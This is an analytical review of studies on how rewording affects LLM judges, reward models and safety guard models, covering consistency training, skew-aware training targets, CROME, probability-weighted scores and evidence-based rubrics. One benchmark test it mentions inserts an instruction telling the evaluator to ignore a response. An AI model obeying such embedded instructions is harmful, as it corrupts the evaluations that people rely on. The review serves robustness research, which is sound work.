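These κ values probably overstate the instability. Fleiss' κ gives a change from 7 to 8 the same weight as a change from 2 to 10, which lowers it on the longer scales. On yes-or-no questions, κ can be low despite high agreement if nearly all the answers are the same, because chance alone would then produce most of the agreement. This may have happened here, since the original wording gave the majority verdict in 94.7% of yes-or-no cases.

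The comparison with people is also uncertain. Ten annotators worked from the same set of rephrased instructions, and Subasic and colleagues report a Fleiss' κ of 0.80 for them, twice the average for the models. But they report a Krippendorff's α of 0.63 for the same annotations. These two statistics are usually close, so the true gap between people and models may be smaller.

Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of GPT-5.1, which measures whether the two models agree. They didn't test whether GPT-5.1's scores change when the instruction is reworded, so the comparison doesn't establish their claim that newer models have this problem too.

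No wording was consistently best. On three datasets with human ratings, the judge's correlation with people was at most 0.02 higher with the best wording than with the original, even though individual scores changed. The similarity between two instructions' embeddings didn't predict how well the resulting scores agreed. Almost all pairs had a similarity between 0.92 and 0.95, while their κ ranged from 0 to 0.7. Because the embedding distances are nearly constant, a Lipschitz ratio that used them would mostly reflect the changes in score.

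Rewording the instruction sometimes changed which AI system ranked first. When a fixed judge ranked four systems by the correctness of their answers, the systems changed places in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, even though judging correctness was one of the steadier tasks. The four systems may have been almost equally good at the questions, in which case a few changed scores among 100 answers would be enough to reorder them. On one set of conversations, the systems never changed places.

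### Asking again only when necessary

Using all five wordings and taking the score that at least three of them produce requires five judgments per text. Subasic and colleagues found that many of these judgments add little. On tasks with more than two possible scores, 37.7% of texts had a majority after three wordings, another 21.1% needed all five, and 41.3% had no majority even after five.

Selective aggregation avoids running every wording on every text. A small classifier reads the text and the instruction and predicts whether the first verdict would match the majority verdict across wordings. If so, the first verdict stands, and if not, the judge tries the other wordings. The classifier caught 85% of the unstable cases and correctly left alone 69% of the stable ones. On instructions from a different source, it correctly left alone 66% of the stable cases, so it had learned more than the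 particular phrases in its training data.

Subasic and colleagues measure robustness as the share of full aggregation's decisions that a method recovers. They report that this method recovers 86%, at about twice the cost of a single judgment. A single judgment recovers 44%, so the method closes about three-quarters of the gap to full aggregation.

The cost is probably too low for tasks with more than two scores. Their calculation assumes that the classifier skips the extra wordings for 69% of all texts, but that rate applies only to stable ones, and only 44% of these texts were stable. The classifier would skip 0.69 × 44% ≈ 31% of texts correctly and 0.15 × 56% ≈ 8% wrongly, leaving 61% that need more judgments. At their average of 4.25 judgments for each of those, the cost is

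0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 4.25 ≈ 3.0

judgments per text. Yes-or-no tasks are much more stable and would cost less, so an average of two is possible only if they make up a large part of the work.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from varying the wording, because Subasic and colleagues didn't compare their method with asking the same question five times. Majority scores correlated better with human ratings than average scores did (0.63 versus 0.54 on one dataset), but this comparison left out the texts with no majority, which are probably the hardest to grade. When they kept those texts and gave them the average score, the majority method beat plain averaging on only one of three datasets.

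### Changing the whole prompting strategy

A developer can do more to an instruction than rephrase it. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, compared nine strategies, which included asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding graded examples, and translating the instruction into the language of the text. Four open models used them to score texts from 1 to 5 in 27 languages, producing just over a million scores. For each factor, Mehrabi and colleagues calculated

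η² = SS_factor / SS_total,

the share of the total variation in scores that the factor accounts for. The judge's identity accounted for 8.7% and the strategy for 1.2%. The interaction between them, meaning differences in how each judge responded to each strategy, accounted for 5.6%.

The 1.2% covers only a strategy's average effect across the four judges, so it can understate how much instructions matter for any one judge. If a strategy raises one judge's scores and lowers another's, the two effects cancel out. For someone who has already chosen a judge, the strategy's effect also includes the interaction, which is how that particular judge responds to the strategy. The average effect and the interaction together account for about 6.8%, not far below the share for the judge. On mathematics, the interaction alone (29.7%) was larger than the effect of the judge (22.2%).

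None of these percentages estimates the effect of a paraphrase, which changes the instructions much less than a switch of strategy does. They also can't be compared directly with the JSS, which is based on matching verdicts rather than variation in scores.

One judge, Gemma 3, may have inflated the interaction. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, and the average score for question answering was above 4.5, but Gemma gave such answers an average of only 2.29 with the plain instruction. Its scores with the other strategies were in line with the other judges' scores. Translating the instruction lowered the scores of another model, Aya Expanse, by 0.32 points and raised Gemma's by 0.83, but much of that rise could reflect Gemma's strangely low starting point.

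Human ratings don't rely on that starting point, so they give better evidence that the right strategy depends on the judge. On translations involving African languages, Mehrabi and colleagues found that translated instructions gave Gemma its highest correlation with human ratings, 0.455, and Aya its lowest, 0.219.

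## Training and averaging to make scores steadier

Developers can make an evaluator less sensitive to wording by training it on paraphrases or by changing how they turn its outputs into a score. Either method can also make it less sensitive to real errors, so judging the result requires a measure of sensitivity to those errors as well as flip rates and accuracy drops.

### Consistency training

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar rewards. Their training data, a public set called HelpSteer2, contains requests x, responses y and human scores s. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a paraphrase ỹ of each response, and training minimized the average of

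(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term is the squared error of the reward, and the second is the squared gap between the rewards for the response and its paraphrase. The constant α sets the weight of the second term and was 10 in the main experiments.

For comparison, they trained a second model by simply adding the paraphrases to the data, each with the human score of its original. The loss is then

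(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)².

Adding paraphrases also favors similar rewards, but much more weakly. If the two rewards are a and b and their average is m, the second loss equals 2(m − s)² + (a − b)²/2, so the squared gap between the rewards has a weight of only ½.

Suppose the human score is 4. If the model gives the original a 4 and the paraphrase a 3, the loss is 1 with added data and 10 with consistency training. If it gives both a 3, the loss is 2 with added data and 1 with consistency training. Consistency training therefore penalizes one right score and one wrong score more than two equally wrong scores here.

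A simplified reward model with a single feature shows how this could reduce sensitivity. Let w be some feature of a response, such as its number of hedges, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that the reward depends on it through c·w. If c₀ is the best weight without the consistency term, the best weight with it is

c = c₀ / (1 + αδ²),

where δ² is the average squared change that paraphrasing makes to the feature. With α = 10 and δ² = 0.1, the weight halves. A feature that paraphrasing never changes keeps its full weight. This is what a developer wants for turns of phrase that have nothing to do with quality. But if the paraphraser often drops the word "may", training will also teach the reward model to pay less attention to hedges.

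### A smaller drop from a lower starting point

Wu and colleagues tested the trained models on reWordBench, where paraphrase is one of many alterations. The table shows ranking accuracy on the original and altered pairs, and the drop between them in percentage points. The last column shows the drop for paraphrase alone.

| Category | Training | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Drop | Drop: paraphrase |
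|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat | Paraphrases added | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| Chat | Consistency | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Chat Hard | Paraphrases added | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| Chat Hard | Consistency | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
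| Safety | Paraphrases added | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Safety | Consistency | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Paraphrases added | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Consistency | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 5.5 |

Consistency training roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs on Chat and Chat Hard, but partly by lowering accuracy on the originals. On Chat, accuracy rose by 4.3 points on altered pairs and fell by 3.1 on the originals. On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtler differences, the loss on the originals was larger than the gain on altered pairs. On Safety, accuracy fell on both, so the smaller drop there is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because HelpSteer2 has no examples aimed at safety.

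They regard accuracy on altered pairs as the better guide to a model's quality, because a model that had memorized the benchmark could get every original pair right and every altered one wrong. Consistency training scored highest on that measure in three of the four categories. Their argument is reasonable if the accuracy lost on the originals came from overfitting, but some of that accuracy may have reflected real sensitivity to text quality, and the results can't separate the two.

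The results for paraphrase itself are surprisingly mixed, given that the same model wrote the paraphrases for training and testing with the same instruction. The drop shrank on Chat and Safety but barely moved on Chat Hard and rose slightly on Reasoning. If the accuracy on original Chat Hard pairs also holds for the pairs in the paraphrase test, the standard model ranked about 64% of the paraphrased pairs correctly and the consistency-trained one about 60%. (The Reasoning figure is puzzling, because that category consists of mathematics and code, which the paraphrase test was supposed to leave out.)

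One possible explanation is that paraphrasing erased the small differences between some Chat Hard responses, which no amount of training could recover.

The benefits extended to alterations that were not in the training data, so the model had learned something more general than how to recognize Llama's paraphrases. The average drop across all alterations except paraphrase fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat and from 17.1 to 8.9 on Chat Hard. One test places the better response above the request and adds an instruction to ignore that response. The drop on this test shrank as α increased.

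### Choosing responses with the steadier model

Wu and colleagues also had a chatbot write 64 responses to each request and used either the standard or the consistency-trained reward model to pick the best. In a further test, they fine-tuned the chatbot on responses picked this way. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared the results, it preferred those obtained with the consistency-trained reward model in up to 59% of cases.

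This advantage is modest, and it was judged by another language model, the same one that wrote the training paraphrases. To check for length bias, the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The consistency-trained model won 58% and 57% of the time when it picked the best of 64 responses, and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% could easily be chance. Still, the results are mildly reassuring, because a reward model that had lost much of its sensitivity to quality would be unlikely to pick better responses.

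### A shared target for guard models

Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models without any human labels. They collected the model's safety scores p₁, …, pₙ for a response's paraphrases, chose one target p̂ for the whole set, and trained the model to reduce

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Unlike Wu and colleagues' loss, this one has no term for accuracy, so a guard model could reduce it to zero by giving every response the same score. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the choice of target and on how much training changes the model. Pinneri and Louizos trained only a small set of added weights, for four passes through the data.

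Training a model to give every paraphrase of a response their mean score tended to push scores towards "safe". Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful response score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. The mean is 0.52, just above the 0.5 threshold, so training would teach the model to call all five safe, although it had correctly scored three of them as harmful. The opposite error, calling a safe response harmful, is less common when most scores are already close to 1, because a few low outliers seldom pull the mean below 0.5. Some of the models trained this way no longer gave any response a score in the lowest bin.

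The median would be 0.30 in this example, but in the experiments it also lowered accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos's own method chooses a target according to the skew of the scores:

1. It converts each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out scores that are bunched near 0 or 1.
2. It uses the quartiles to check whether the scores have a long tail on one side.
3. If a few scores are unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few are unusually low, it is the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

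Most of the five scores in the example are low, so the target is 0.25 and the model learns to reject all the versions. The rule also follows the majority when the majority is wrong. If the model mistakenly gives high scores to four polite wordings of a harmful proposal and a low score to one blunt wording, the target will be high and the model will learn to accept the blunt wording too.

Accuracy on the human-labeled BeaverTails benchmark suggests that this didn't happen often. With skew-aware targets, accuracy rose for five of the six guard models and was almost unchanged for the sixth, and the average gain was about 1.6 percentage points. With mean or median targets, it fell slightly on average. These results are the best signs that the skew-aware models had not become indiscriminate, though the two ShieldGemma models still labeled only about 49% of responses correctly.

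### What the average flip rate hides

The main result is that the average flip rate fell substantially for all six models after training with skew-aware targets, but that average weights the three bins equally even though they differ in size. The table shows this average and two other flip rates before and after training.

| Guard model | Average of the three bins | All responses scored 0.5 or more | Safe bin, exaggerated styles |
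|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 11.5% → 10.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 9.7% → 4.0% |

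(Some of the averages after training don't match the paper's own bin rates. Those for the 8B LLaMA Guard average 27.8%, for instance. The direction is the same for all six models.)

In five of the six models, flips became more common among responses that the model rated safe. The great majority of responses are probably rated safe, so the total number of flips may have risen. In the earlier example of 1,500 responses scored by the 8B LLaMA Guard, flips would rise from about 21 to about 35 if the same number of responses scored below 0.5.

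More flips among safe-rated responses could be an improvement if the model now catches harmful paraphrases it used to miss, but nobody has labeled the responses to check. In the exaggerated styles, which the training data did not include, flips among safe-rated responses rose for three models and fell for the other three. Flips among unsafe-rated responses fell for all six.

The bin average can be misleading because it can fall even when every flip remains. This can happen with temperature scaling, a simpler adjustment that divides a score's log-odds by a constant T and converts the result back to a score. With T = 5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.64. No score crosses 0.5, so scaling changes no labels and removes no flips. Yet it lowered the bin average for four of the six models, including ShieldGemma 9B, where it fell from 29.8% to 1.1%. Thousands of stable responses can move from the safe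 bin to the ambiguous one and lower its flip rate. Training also moves scores between bins, so some of the fall in the first column may have the same cause.

In Pinneri and Louizos's examples, training brought improvement but also new problems. The score of the proposal to seclude people with mental disabilities fell from 0.26 to 0.09, and that of its official-sounding version fell from 0.87 to 0.25, so the model rejected both. A statement that the Mexican flag should not be displayed in the United States rose from 0.21 to 0.56, while a pirate version fell from 0.85 to 0.44. This narrowed the gap between them, but their labels swapped. The score of "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is ordinary security advice, fell from 0.90 to 0.44, changing its label to "unsafe".

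### Training on real differences as well

A reward model's sensitivity to quality can also be protected more directly, by training it on pairs of answers that differ in quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CROME that does this. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists the traits that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these traits, and the reward model trains on each pair with the better version marked as the winner.

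To teach invariance, CROME takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use for that question, so the pair counts as a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 apart. Longer or better-formatted answers therefore gain nothing from their style when they are irrelevant. This may not extend to relevant answers, since a reward model could learn to ignore style only when both answers miss the question.

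Srivastava and colleagues also tried using paraphrases as ties. They warn that a paraphrase may alter the content that determines quality, and that paraphrasers don't produce the kind of variety a reward model is exposed to in use. For a third kind of tie, they rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. All three kinds made the reward model more robust than training on quality differences alone. Ties based on unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, and the matched rewrites gave the best results on reWordBench.

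They mainly compare against RRM, a 2024 method for debiasing reward models that adds comparisons involving responses to other requests to the training data. Debiasing aims to reduce the preference for length and formatting, which was strong in RM-Bench. Some methods penalize a particular bias, such as a preference for length, but developers must know the bias in advance. These methods can also remove useful information, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

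When Gemma 2 9B chose between pairs of responses, its accuracy on the original RewardBench was 81.2% with standard training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with CROME. Most of CROME's advantage came from safety and reasoning items. In this setup, robustness training coincided with better recognition of real differences between responses. However, CROME was less accurate than RRM on Chat in five of six combinations of base model and reward-model type, and on Chat Hard in three.

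CROME also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 alterations in a reconstruction of reWordBench, but mainly because it was more accurate to begin with. In a version that used a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, to write the training pairs, altering the inputs lowered CROME's average accuracy by 17.3 points, from 85.2% to 67.9%, and RRM's by almost the same amount, 17.9 points, from 82.5% to 64.7%. With standard training, the drop was 20.6 points.

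The method also worked when the reward models picked the best of many responses. With 32 responses per request, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick in 45% of cases and the standard model's in 22%, and the rest were ties. On a safety benchmark, CROME's picks complied with fewer harmful requests than the other models' picks but refused harmless requests about as often, so CROME was not simply favoring refusals.

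### Probability-weighted scores

Developers can make a prompted judge's grades less jumpy without training it. A judge that outputs its most likely grade discards the probabilities of the others, and a probability-weighted score keeps them:

s = Σ k · pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of grade k. If a paraphrase shifts the chances of a 4 and a 3 from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the most likely grade drops by a full point, but the weighted score drops by only 0.02, from 3.51 to 3.49.

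The weighted score has a bound much like the Lipschitz condition. It can change by at most the width of the scale times the total variation distance between the score probabilities before and after a paraphrase. On a scale from 1 to 5, a distance of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.08. The bound does not limit how far a paraphrase can move the probabilities.

Weighting grades by their probabilities doesn't necessarily reduce the average change in score. Suppose a judge assigns all its probability to grades 3 and 4, and the probability of a 4 is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across many texts. If rewording lowers that probability by two percentage points, the most likely grade drops by a full point for about 2% of texts and stays the same for the rest. The weighted score drops by 0.02 for nearly all texts. The average drop is 0.02 either way, but with weighting no text loses a full point.

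The weighted score can also show changes that don't alter the whole grade. If the chance of a 4 falls from 95% to 60%, with a 3 as the only alternative, the whole grade stays at 4 but the weighted score falls from 3.95 to 3.60. This helps it register real errors, such as a wrong date that lowers the chance of a 4 but leaves it the most likely grade.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combine probability weighting with a finer scale. Their judge grades from 1 to 100, and a program takes the probability-weighted average and converts it to the usual 5-point range. They measured how often the scores of two responses conflicted with the same judge's direct comparison of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, this conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. An earlier form of probability weighting had lowered it to 15.8%, so most of the gain comes from using the probabilities.

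The experiment compares two ways of judging the same texts, so it doesn't measure whether scores change when a text is paraphrased. Part of the improvement also comes simply from having fewer ties. Whole-number grades often tie, which counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, while weighted scores rarely tie. For Llama 3.1 70B, the weighted scores were closer to the human-checked scores than the whole-number grades were in 52% to 55% of cases, depending on the scale. For the smallest judge, with 3 billion parameters, they were closer in only 45% of cases on the 5-point scale.

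Wang and colleagues treat comparisons similarly. Judges usually see each pair in both orders, and the result is a tie if the verdicts disagree. TrustJudge instead adds each response's probabilities of winning across the two orders. If response A has a 55% chance of winning in one order and 40% in the other, and response B has 45% and 60%, B wins by 1.05 to 0.95. For Llama 3.1 70B, agreement with the human-checked preferences rose slightly, from 80.4% to 81.6%. However, the method addresses the order of the responses, not their wording.

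The paper's printed scoring formula applies the exponential function to probabilities, which anyone reusing the method should check. Taken literally, the formula would give a judge that put all its probability on 5 an average of about 3.5 on the 1–5 scale, making scores steadier by squeezing them all towards the middle. The accompanying text refers instead to logits, the raw values from which a model calculates probabilities, and using these would avoid the problem.

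Weighting also changes the score less when the judge is nearly certain of one grade. In a test with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the conflict rate fell only from 58.8% to 49.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge. Another possibility is that once a model has written out its reasoning, it puts almost all its probability on one grade.

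### Averaging over paraphrases or penalizing the spread

A developer can also paraphrase the text several times at scoring time and average the scores. With k independent paraphrases, the variance due to wording falls from σ_w² to σ_w²/k, so four paraphrases halve the standard deviation but require four judgments per text. Averaging has the same weakness as consistency training. If an error should lower the score by 2 points but the paraphraser corrects it in half of the versions, the average falls by only 1.

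Another option is to subtract a penalty from scores that vary a lot. Agarwal and colleagues do this for evaluators of image captions, in a method they call invariance-calibrated scoring. For each image and caption, they apply a family of harmless changes, such as moving an object or adding an irrelevant adjective, and take the median absolute change in score, Δ. The adjusted score is

Ŝ = S − λ Σ w_T Δ_T,

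where T runs over the families of changes, w_T is the weight of each family, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Averaging gives every wording of a text the same score, while a penalty can widen the gaps between them. Suppose four wordings of a caption score 0.80, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.84. Averaging gives all of them 0.775. With λ = 1, the penalty subtracts the median distance between a wording's score and the other three. The first wording loses 0.06 and falls to 0.74, and the second loses 0.08 and falls to 0.64, so the gap between them grows from 0.08 to 0.10. A penalty makes more sense for choosing between different responses, because it counts against a response whose high score depends on its particular wording.

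Agarwal and colleagues report that their adjustment roughly halved the median sensitivity overall, with the largest reductions for changes to where objects appear in the image. To protect accuracy, they required the adjusted scores' rank correlation with two other caption evaluators, UMIC and FLEUR, to stay within 0.01 of its original value. This only weakly protects sensitivity to real errors, because both were among the five evaluators the study found to react to harmless changes.

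### Rubrics that require evidence

For prompted judges, a more structured grading procedure can limit how much any one phrase affects the score. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such procedure, called RULERS. A language model first turns a written rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every text. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence from the text, and a program checks the citations. For a quality with five items, marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 add up to 6 out of 10, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. If a paraphrase changes one mark by one step, the score moves by half a point before rounding.

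A regression fitted to 200 human-graded texts then combines these scores, much as in the short-answer scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested. A final step adjusts the combined scores to match the distribution of the human grades. This keeps the texts in the same order but can magnify small changes. If many texts have nearly equal scores before the adjustment, a slight change in one text's score can move it past many others and into a different grade.

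When GPT-4o graded student essays, RULERS had an agreement with human graders of 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the best of four other methods (on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger errors count more). When Llama 3.1 8B graded summaries, a simpler checklist method did better than RULERS, at 0.26 compared with 0.21. RULERS had the advantage of the 200 human-graded texts, which the other methods didn't use, although Hong and colleagues report that calibration alone doesn't explain the gains.

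RULERS agrees closely with human grades, which suggests that it remains sensitive to quality, at least for the qualities on its checklist. A serious error that no checklist item covers may leave the score unchanged. Checking that a citation follows the rules also doesn't show that it supports the mark.

The stability test in this study reworded the rubric but not the graded texts. Hong and colleagues report that RULERS changed its scores less than the other methods. Fixing the checklist prevents only some of the variation, however, because the language model that writes it may produce a different checklist if the rubric is reworded, or even if it is given the same rubric again.
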